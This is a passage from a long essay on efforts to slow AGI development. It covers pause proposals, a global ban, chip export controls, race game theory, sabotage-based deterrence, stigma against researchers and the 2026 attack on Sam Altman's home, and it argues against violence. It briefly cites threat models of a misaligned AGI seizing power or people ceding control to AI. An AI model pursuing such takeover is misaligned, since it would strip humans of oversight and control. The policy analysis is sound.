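A six-month pause ends on a fixed date, even if no safety problem has been solved. After the letter, Tegmark moved towards a pause that would end when developers met a standard. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter* quotes him as saying that agreeing on safety standards "will naturally cause the pause", because developers could not go ahead with a more powerful model until it met the standards.

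The Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute published in October 2025 and Tegmark used to tell his two camps apart, follows this approach. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public clearly supports it. They accept other AI, including systems more powerful than GPT-4. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* says the aim was to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. People who privately want to slow down are more likely to say so if they know that others agree.

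The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. With such varied signatories, the demand for a prohibition is hard to dismiss as the concern of one party or profession.

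The institute also published a poll of Americans. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because someone can want more regulation and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first. The 64% is a better measure of support for a delay, though people may answer differently when they hear what they would lose by waiting.

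Russell, who signed both documents, says the new one "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The signatories would indeed allow superintelligence if their conditions were met, but scientists may never reach a broad consensus on whether a machine cleverer than they are is safe. Ben Goertzel made a similar complaint in 2010 about the demand for a proof of friendliness. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists, and if nobody can, the prohibition is permanent in practice.

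### A worldwide ban

Yudkowsky's 2023 essay made the strictest proposal, an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and limit the computing power used to train any model. They would lower the limit as methods improved, which would deal with much of the overhang problem. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky called for a global ban again in a 2025 book with Nate Soares, who had signed the pause letter. Other researchers have since drafted an international agreement that might postpone superintelligence for decades.

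One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought governments would ignore any such rules themselves and carry on in secret, leaving the most dangerous research to the most heavily armed organisations. But large data centres are hard to hide. Tegmark told Albergotti that they use megawatts of power and are detectable from space. He also pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so powerful AI may eventually need much less hardware. Inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller clusters, and the ban would become harder to enforce every year.

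The threat of airstrikes alarmed many readers. Yudkowsky was asking states to enforce an international agreement, and did not suggest that individuals should attack anyone. But a threat to bomb another country's data centres could start a war. The ban is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than it raises the risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky is nearly certain that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, so he readily accepts the added risk of war.

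The question is harder for people who are less certain. On LessWrong, a reader who put the risk at about 1% said that Yudkowsky's proposals would be deranged if that estimate was right, but acceptable if the risk was above 50%. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, which would justify several decades of safety research, though such research does not require a ban. The person-affecting calculation used earlier for Mechanize requires each year of delay to remove at least 0.75 percentage points of risk. By that standard, a 1% risk could justify a delay of at most 16 months, and a thirty-year ban would have to remove at least 22.5 points. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much smaller reduction for each year of delay.

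A reader in the same discussion also suggested a way to make it easier for companies to agree to a halt. Each lab and government would promise to stop if enough of the others did, so none would have to stop alone. The reader thought several heads of AI companies ought to support this, given what they had already said about the danger.

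## DeepSeek and export controls: slowing a rival country

Companies in one country might agree to stop together, because their government can enforce the agreement. No authority can do that for the United States and China, and the US government has mostly tried to slow only China. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, while American companies continue to develop AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is among the best-known supporters of these export controls. He also thinks AI could end in catastrophe, so he needs to explain why he supports slowing Chinese companies but not his own.

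### Admired engineers, unwelcome customers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that shows its reasoning before it answers, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. The release raised doubts about export controls on chips, since DeepSeek might have needed fewer chips to build R1, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls hadn't failed.

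Amodei found R1 less interesting than V3, the model underneath it, in which he saw "genuine and impressive innovations" in efficiency. DeepSeek had improved the way a model stores its work on earlier words, and had pushed further a design in which only part of the network works on each word. Amodei thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost. He also thought people should have expected roughly that saving, since he guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about fourfold every year. The difference this time was that a Chinese company had been the first to show it.

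He called DeepSeek's staff very talented and said they seemed to be curious researchers who just wanted to make useful technology. He objected to the government they answer to, which he accused of human rights violations and aggression abroad. People admired their skill but also saw it as a reason for concern, as they did with John Carmack.

Amodei expected companies to spend any savings on training still better models, so cheaper training wouldn't make chips less important. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China had the chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of it to military use. If China didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while, and because AI can help build better AI, their temporary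 lead might become a lasting one. He said he wanted to deny China military dominance, but not the medical and economic benefits of AI.

Amodei's argument is about which country leads in AI. The essay doesn't discuss the danger that people lose control of AI, or propose that American companies use their lead to go more slowly. Amodei also heads a company that competes with DeepSeek, although he denies that the controls are a way to "duck the competition".

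Amodei's figure for falling costs suggests how long the controls could delay a rival. If the computing power a given model needs falls by three quarters each year, and both sides have equally good methods, a country with a quarter of America's chips can match today's best American model in about a year, and one with a sixteenth can do it in about two. He thinks AI that builds better AI might make that delay permanent.

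### What the controls have done

American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the scheme. That December, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January: shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the chips faced a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States. The official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports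 to China* cites three unnamed people who said he pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

Few of the chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July, even though Washington had licensed more buyers. By then much of the resistance came from China. Beijing restricted imports because it wants to depend less on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That is twelve times as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but didn't say why.

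Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American officials had earlier advised that selling computing power was outside the controls, because the seller doesn't ship anything to the customer. But a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, about 750 H100s or H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there pass chips on.

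Smuggling is also part of the problem. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government has never let it sell to China, recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses. Amodei had argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion, and a few discoveries like this one are compatible with his claim.

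It is hard to say how much the export controls have slowed China. Amodei's estimate of a seven-to-ten-month gap dates from early 2025 and doesn't isolate the effect of the controls. DeepSeek probably bought many of its chips while the rules still allowed it, and Chinese companies might have trailed even without the controls. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that shutting American chipmakers out would help their Chinese competitors. Beijing's refusal of the H200 gives his argument some support, since it shows that the government is willing to go without good chips now so that its own industry can grow.

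The refusal is also evidence against the common view that China's government believes it is in a race to superintelligence that will be decided in the next year or two. A government that believed this would be unlikely to leave 600,000 useful chips in storage. It may be preparing for a longer contest, or it may not see AGI as the goal at all.

### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

Amodei worries about losing to China, and a Chinese planner might worry about losing to America. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that they won't slow down even once they believe that AGI could kill everyone.

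Two players can each deploy AGI. With probability π it is aligned, and whoever deployed it wins a prize worth V while the other gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever caused it. Deploying costs I. The average results are

going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival go first: −(1 − π)D

Both lines include the same loss from catastrophe, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Going first is better by πV − I, so each player will want to go first as soon as V is greater than I ÷ π. But a player expects to gain from deploying only if the first line is above zero, which requires V to be greater than (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. The width of this range is (1 − π)D ÷ π, so it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

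The table uses invented figures. The prize is worth 20, deploying costs 1, and AGI is 80% likely to be aligned.

| Loss from a catastrophe | You go first | The rival goes first | Gain from going first | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | −1 | 15 | 0 |
| 100 | −5 | −20 | 15 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −185 | −200 | 15 | 0 |

In every row, going first is worth 15 more than coming second. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. A more destructive war therefore gives it more reason to wait.

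The last column, which isn't part of Tan's comparison, changes the conclusion. If the loss is 100 and the rival will hold back, you get 0 by waiting and −5 by deploying, so you should wait. The same is true throughout the suicide region, because deploying has a negative result there by definition. The catastrophe cancels out only for a player who thinks the rival will deploy if they don't. Tan assumes that the race has already started. He acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both players can still choose, allows stable cooperation when the danger is large enough. Katja Grace's halfway game, in which each player should copy the other, has the same structure.

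Mutual waiting can easily break down, though. AGI will probably become more valuable and safer with time, but if each player expects the other to deploy it eventually, each has a reason to deploy slightly earlier than the other. Fear of being preempted can then bring the deployment date forward step by step.

### A more careful player

Suppose now that your AGI is 90% likely to be aligned and your rival's only 80%. If a catastrophe costs 100, going first gives you 7 and letting the rival go first gives you −20. The advantage of going first has grown from 15 to 27. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the advantage is 117. The loss no longer cancels out, because you are less likely to cause it, and Tan calls the extra term the "saviour premium":

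gain from going first = πV − I + D × (your chance of alignment − the rival's)

This is the careful-builder argument in a single line. It implies that the more a player fears catastrophe and the less it trusts its rival, the more it wants to hurry. At a loss of 100, the careful player would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, just to stop the rival from deploying first. If both players believe they are the careful one, at least one is wrong, but both hurry.

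The formula also has a more hopeful implication, which Tan doesn't dwell on. For the less careful player, the last term is negative. Suppose its system is 70% likely to be aligned and the rival's is 80%. At a loss of 100 it still gains 3 by going first, but at a loss of 1,000 it would lose 87. A player that knows it is the more dangerous one therefore has a reason to hold back, and a stronger one as the stakes rise. Shared safety tests that both sides trusted could slow the race for this reason alone, because they would make it harder for a careless player to believe that the world is safer if it wins.

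Tan also considers what happens if each side can see the other's progress, for instance by monitoring its chips. Early on, this reduces the pressure to rush, because a leader that knows its rival is years away can wait until its own system is safe. Near the end, it may be destabilising, because a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. In the example above, the player with the 70% system does this when the loss is 100, although everyone would be safer if it let its rival deploy the 80% system.

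For this reason Tan wants to combine monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the example with equal players and a loss of 100, promising the loser a quarter of the prize only raises the value at which players start to rush from 1.25 to 2.5, while going first isn't worthwhile until the prize exceeds 26. The winner would have to give away nearly 49% to hold deployment back until the two players would benefit as a pair. No government has offered anything close to that. Tan also proposes a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the player who goes first can lose the deposit, so it doesn't cancel out. The ideal deposit is twice the loss from a catastrophe, which nobody could pay if the catastrophe were extinction, but smaller deposits would still have some effect.

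### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a country harms itself by racing, even if it wins. They describe a racing country as one that tries to get AGI before anyone else, and so avoids anything that slows its own work and tries to slow its competitors. Export controls fit that description when the country imposing them puts no limits on itself.

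They begin by listing ways a race could go wrong. A misaligned AGI might seize power, or a small group might use a perfectly aligned AGI to seize it. A country might start a war because it fears falling behind. Rapid changes might overwhelm institutions one after another, or people might gradually hand over decisions to AI until they have no control left. Alignment research directly addresses only the first of these. Preventing the others depends on laws, treaties and habits, and AI can't speed up a legislature or build trust between governments as easily as it can speed up programming.

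Nuclear weapons make this worse. Peace between nuclear powers depends partly on neither being able to destroy all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack. If AI helps one country find the other's submarines, or the other merely believes it has, both may keep their nuclear forces ready to launch at the first sign of attack.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research is testing whether a model is dangerous, and finding that it is helps only if the developer can stop, which a country in a race can't easily do. If the country also develops AI twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next.

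Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether AGI would give the winner the "decisive strategic advantage" that racers expect, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. This might require being many steps ahead of the rival instead of one. A rival can close a gap by stealing a model, or it can sabotage the leader's data centres. A leader might get far enough ahead by having AI improve itself very quickly, but would also be more likely to lose control of the AI.

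They express the argument as changes to a simple game, in which the numbers only rank the results from better to worse for you. The first figure is what supporters of racing believe, and the second is the correction.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4, corrected to 3 | 2, corrected to 1 |

Before the correction, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this no longer holds, because racing gains nothing if the rival holds back. But it loses nothing either, and racing is still better if the rival races, so on these numbers a cautious government would race in case its rival does.

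Their argument therefore also depends on cooperation bringing benefits of its own, such as shared safety methods and protection against misuse. Suppose this raises the value of holding back together from 3 to 4. Taken literally, these numbers mean you should hold back if you think the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the value rises only to 3.1, you need to be about 91% sure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that your own restraint makes the rival's more likely, because a country that sees its opponent racing will conclude that it has no choice but to race. They wrote in 2025 that neither country was truly in a race to AGI yet. The research they cited found little evidence that China was pursuing one, which is consistent with the H200s in Hong Kong.

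### The case for keeping a lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race to build AGI. So someone who thinks China or another rival will go ahead regardless can accept most of their argument and still want their own country to stay ahead.

Bostrom wanted the leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, and a country can do the same only if it has a lead. Export controls could create the calm period in Tan's model, when the leader knows that nobody else can deploy soon. They don't require China's consent, so they are easier to put in place than a treaty. A chip shortage also gives Beijing a reason to negotiate and Washington something to offer. Many people in democracies would also fear an authoritarian government with unmatched AI nearly as much as an AI that nobody controls.

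All of this depends on the leader using its lead for caution. Suppose again that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. A lead of seven to ten months then lowers it by 1.2 to 1.7 points if the leader waits for the whole of it, and by nothing if the leader keeps racing. The controls may also make cooperation less likely. Suppose, with more invented figures, that a treaty would add five years of preparation, lowering the chance of catastrophe by ten points, and that the controls reduce the treaty's chance of success from 20% to 10%. On average, that raises the chance of catastrophe by one point, so the controls make the world safer only if the leader uses more than six months of its lead to prepare.

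So someone who fears AGI can slow a rival and keep building without contradicting themselves, if they intend to use the extra time to make AI safer and can be held to that. An American law requiring developers to wait while they were ahead would make this intention much easier to believe. Without something like it, people in China have good reason to see the controls as an attempt to win, and Amodei's essay gives them little reason to think otherwise.

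### Threatening each other's projects

A lead could also provoke the country that is behind. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed turning that reaction into a deterrent, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, each major power would warn the others that it would disable any project aimed at superintelligence, preferably by covert sabotage or cyberattack, and by military force only as a last resort. If the powers believed these warnings, they would not start such a project.

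The threat works like the deposit in Tan's model. It penalizes only whoever tries to go first, so it doesn't cancel out. It also needs no treaty, whereas the airstrikes Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed would have enforced an international agreement.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect valuable AI projects to become much harder to sabotage, since their owners will protect them better and may use AI to do so. The only threat left might then be a missile strike. A government might also wrongly believe that a rival was training a dangerous model, especially if the rival had begun to hide its work. If the rival was a nuclear power, an attack based on that mistake could escalate quickly. The threat also deters only governments that believe it, and one that regards superintelligence as a fantasy won't expect anyone to attack a data centre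 to prevent it.

Like a worldwide ban, deterrence would stop working if developers no longer needed large data centres. At best, the threat would then have allowed more time for safety research and diplomacy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say which of the two is more likely to do so. Given that uncertainty, it makes sense to try ways of slowing down that don't depend on a threat of attack before relying on deterrence.

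Wang is still concerned about superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes an essay he published on 22 November 2026, in which he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led a first round that month, and that the governments set the next for 27 November.

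An incident channel is useful. If an AI system that escaped from an American company attacked a Chinese network, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel could also reduce the danger of mistakes under a deterrence regime. But it doesn't let either country check what the other is training, which Tan's calm period requires.

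Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Chinese state media reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included the military agreement, so it will be hard to hold either leader to it. The agreement would also leave companies free to build AGI for civilian use.

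At the summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he also said people had to be careful with it. China's commerce ministry had already promised unspecified countermeasures to the chip rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). In principle, Washington could relax its controls in return for inspections of the largest training runs in both countries. But this would require Beijing to want the chips, and it is currently turning many of them away.

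## Stigma, work slowdowns and the attack on Sam Altman's house

Governments can withhold chips from a rival or threaten its data centres. A private person who hopes an AGI project fails has fewer options, and mainly has to decide how to treat the people who work on it. Some opponents stay friends with the builders and try to influence them. Others want society to shun the builders, or want employees to keep their jobs but do them badly. Prosecutors say that a young man who feared that AI would cause human extinction tried to kill Sam Altman in April 2026.

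### Staying on good terms

Scott Alexander's readers often asked why the AI safety movement wasn't more hostile to AI companies. In 2022 he compared the situation of people who worried about AI, roughly, to a world where oil companies and environmentalists both belonged to a "fossil fuel community". In that world, Exxon and Greenpeace would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Two of the biggest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people worried about AI had helped to found and fund the leading labs.

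He answered that the case for turning against the AI companies was "pretty slim". He argued that a campaign of shame would mostly hurt the companies that could feel ashamed, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the lead would then pass to companies that cared less. He asked whether readers would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044. Those three companies, he said, also paid for good safety research, gave safety researchers their latest models, and were listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. He added that the safety field needs recruits from the rest of AI research, and that a campaign might lead those researchers to see the field as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

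Alexander made up the dates, and admitted that the real gap might be thirty years instead of four. The length of the gap can change which company is safer. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the careful lab, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company gets there first and 20% if a careless one does, and that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance by two percentage points. Four more years would lower the careless company's figure to 12%, so the careful company would still be slightly safer. If the gap were longer than five years, waiting for the careless company would be safer.

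Events since then have given less support to his fear of losing researchers' goodwill, which Steven Byrnes shared. In July 2026, after three years of open letters and protests, AI company employees still signed their own letter about a slower pace. Most of that campaigning was fairly polite, though, so it is weak evidence of how researchers would react to real hostility.

### Treating a company as an enemy

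Friendliness can also keep people quiet. In 2023, staff at the AI company Conjecture wrote that they knew more about attitudes inside the labs than they could say, because people had told them things in private and because they expected to be punished for breaking "niceness norms", which they thought were often naive and harmful. They warned readers not to assume that a pleasant person had a good plan, or any plan. They wanted everyone to ask acquaintances at the labs whether they favoured racing and how their employer intended to align its systems, and to pass on the answers. They argued that silence helps people who tell each listener what he or she wants to hear.

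Asking these questions does nobody wrong, and anyone who builds a technology that might kill people should expect them. Sharing the answers privately is harder to defend, because the person they are about can't correct mistakes, and people will say less if they expect their remarks to be repeated. Evan Hubinger's public admission in 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence was much more useful than a rumour would have been. The Conjecture staff acknowledged their own bias, since outsiders could see their company as a competitor of the labs.

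A later essay on how to think about enemies used Greenpeace as its example, and in the comments its author complained that the LessWrong community had supported AI companies it should have opposed. Eliezer Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, and Paul Christiano had done safety research at OpenAI that later helped to produce ChatGPT. The author argued that if people had regarded OpenAI as an enemy, they would have expected it to use all its research to race to AGI, including what it called safety research. Treating a company as an enemy, in this sense, means expecting it to work against your goals and no longer helping it, but the author also advised staying polite and professional.

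One critic accepted that the community might need to be more negative about OpenAI, but wanted stricter standards of evidence. The critic thought that greater rigour improves criticism without softening it, and that the author could have attacked Greenpeace twice as hard if every claim had been supported.

Most people could accept this version of enmity, since nobody has a right to introductions, donations or free advice. But it encourages opponents to judge people's work before examining it. Christiano's work at OpenAI may have helped alignment more than it helped ChatGPT, and someone who already considers OpenAI an enemy is unlikely to look into it. An opponent may also fail to notice when a company makes a real offer to slow down.

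### Moral disgust

In a 2023 essay, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller forecast a much harsher kind of opposition, without taking a position on whether it would be good. He argued that most AGI forecasts focus on how hard AGI is to build and assume that talent and money will keep arriving, but that a moral backlash could cut off both. People might come to see AI research as evil after losing their jobs to AI, feeling sickened by its sexual uses, or seeing terrorists use it to kill.

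Miller wrote that disgust spreads by contagion, so anyone who dealt with AI researchers would seem tainted too. Investors would sell shares in Microsoft because of its link with OpenAI. Lawyers, banks, landlords and caterers would turn AI companies away. He expected most researchers to leave the field, because they were used to high status, had little practice at being hated, and could move to computer games or cybersecurity for good pay.

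Miller gave precedents for stigma leading to regulation. Governments agreed fairly easily to ban chemical weapons once the public had seen what gas did to soldiers in the First World War. Revulsion at human cloning in the 1990s led to laws and scientific norms against it. Laws can also loosen as stigma fades, as happened when many American states legalised cannabis. Miller thought that global regulation of AI was probably impossible unless a global stigma came first.

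The gas example doesn't support shunning researchers, because people were disgusted mainly by the weapon. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's gas programme, received a Nobel Prize soon after the war for his work on making ammonia. The public also reacted against gas after seeing its victims. Nobody will see the victims of human extinction in advance, so a stigma against AI would have to come from smaller harms, such as unemployment, and it might fade if governments dealt with those harms.

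Public opinion has moved in Miller's direction since 2023. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* cites a survey in which most American voters said that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. Judging by Anthropic's expected valuation, this disapproval hasn't kept investors away from the company, though much stronger hostility still might.

Stigma could also make the labs more dangerous. Miller himself noted that researchers in controversial fields such as behaviour genetics are now a self-selected group with thick skins. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and 30 of them worry about extinction. If stigma drives out half of those 30 and a tenth of the others, the lab loses 22 people, and the worried researchers fall from 30% of the staff to 19%. The lab works more slowly until it hires replacements, but it has fewer people who might object to a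 reckless decision.

Stigma would also spread to safety researchers. Many of them work at the labs, take money from them or need access to their models, and people who refuse to rent a flat to an AI engineer are unlikely to ask whether she works on safety. It would make honest discussion harder too. Cal Newport had a point when he used the admissions by Hubinger and Samuel Marks to attack their employer, but fewer people will make such admissions as the consequences get worse.

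Stigma can also harm people who had no part in the work, such as researchers' children. Miller imagined nurseries refusing these children, parents disowning researchers, and police officers finding researchers too disgusting to protect. Blame is fair only if it falls on the person responsible, is proportionate to what they did, and ends when they stop. The disgust Miller described doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions, and the idea that police might decline to protect researchers comes close to inviting attacks on them.

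Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, asks for something much milder. In 2025 he urged people who believe that AI could kill everyone to say so plainly and without embarrassment. He thought that speakers who sound ashamed of the belief teach their listeners to see it as shameful. A person following his advice could tell an engineer, "I think your work may kill my children, and I wish you would stop," and still invite her to dinner. She would know where her friend stood and could explain why she disagreed. By contrast, when Holly Elmore called one of Mechanize's founders a traitor, much of the argument that followed was about loyalty rather than danger.

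People can ignore a plain warning, as many at the labs have. But giving one wrongs nobody and does no lasting damage if the speaker is mistaken.

### Doing bad work on purpose

In 2026, amid anger over OpenAI's dealings with the US military, a LessWrong post argued that the company's employees were obliged only to stop doing good work, because everyone, including them, would gain if OpenAI slowed down. Others had told them that they had a duty to resign at once. The main reply to the post was that staying on while withholding good work is dishonest. Employees who stay let their colleagues believe that they are all on the same side, and anyone who exploits that belief gives future employers and friends a reason to distrust every agreement with them. The employees could simply resign instead, since engineers at OpenAI can easily find other well-paid jobs.

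Defenders answered that a contract requires certain work but not devotion, and that OpenAI had first abandoned its founding promise to be an open, charitable project. That is a fair reason to do no more than the job requires and to say so, but it doesn't excuse pretending to do more. Labs that suspected worried employees of deliberately working badly would stop hiring people with similar worries, including those who had taken no part. Deliberately poor work could also make an AI system less safe without delaying it. A strike is much easier to defend, because the employer knows what is happening and why, and can respond.

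### The attack in April 2026

Early on Friday 10 April 2026, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, set fire to a gate and ran away. According to the federal complaint described in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco*, he then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters and told guards he would burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt in the attack.

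Investigators say the man charged in the attack was carrying a document that named AI executives and referred to "our impending extinction". According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), he wrote in it that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill.

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard at the house, though officials had not said whether Altman was home. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) quotes her calling the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life." The suspect's public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that it was "a property crime at best" and that her client had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

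In May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which carry between 19 years and life in prison. He also faces federal charges with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Ward as saying that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might have been involved (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

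ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that, after a hearing on 8 July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing it yet. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, so the prosecutors had yet to prove any of this account.

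### The reaction

Groups that campaign against unsafe AI condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None called explicitly for violence, though someone had flagged one as ambiguous.

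Altman responded the same day with a blog post that included a photograph of his husband and baby. He wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", that the democratic process must stay more powerful than companies, and that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer called the attack terrifying and morally wrong, but thought the appeal for calm rang hollow. In 2015 Altman himself had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Since then, Platformer argued, OpenAI had lobbied against a safety bill in California, worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

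Altman can reasonably ask people not to incite violence, but he can't expect them to stop describing the danger, because he describes it in much the same words. If a warning became wrong whenever a violent person might hear it, he and the other executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction would have to withdraw it. Speakers can still avoid language that makes violence seem deserved. Others can check and dispute the claim that AI may kill everyone, but comparing an engineer to a mass murderer, as a few of Ben Goertzel's critics did in 2010, suggests how the engineer ought to be treated.

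Platformer also argued that people who can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. That gives a company that fears attacks a selfish reason to leave lawful opponents some chance of winning, though it doesn't make OpenAI's lobbying responsible for a firebomb.

### Does a high risk of extinction justify violence?

Some people who reject warnings about AI say the warnings lead directly to attacks like this one. They reason that if AGI will probably kill eight billion people, then hurting a few of its builders must be justified. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of catastrophe but does not advocate attacks by individuals, so either he is inconsistent or their reasoning is incomplete.

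The argument for violence leaves out several premises. Even if the risk of catastrophe is 99% if nobody stops the builders, it doesn't follow that a particular act of violence would stop them, that nothing better is available, or that the victims have lost their right not to be attacked.

The argument for violence is most persuasive as a case of defending others, but an attack on an AI executive does not meet the conditions that justify such defence. A bystander may ram a car that is speeding towards a crowd, even if the driver means no harm and gets hurt, because the bystander can see the danger, knows that ramming the car will end it, and has no time to do anything else. The danger from AI is disputed and lies in the future, the company will carry on under someone else, and there is time to campaign, sue, vote and argue. Fire also endangers anyone nearby, such as a guard, a neighbour or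 a baby. Attacking employees is even harder to justify, since each contributes very little to the total risk and many took their jobs believing they were reducing it.

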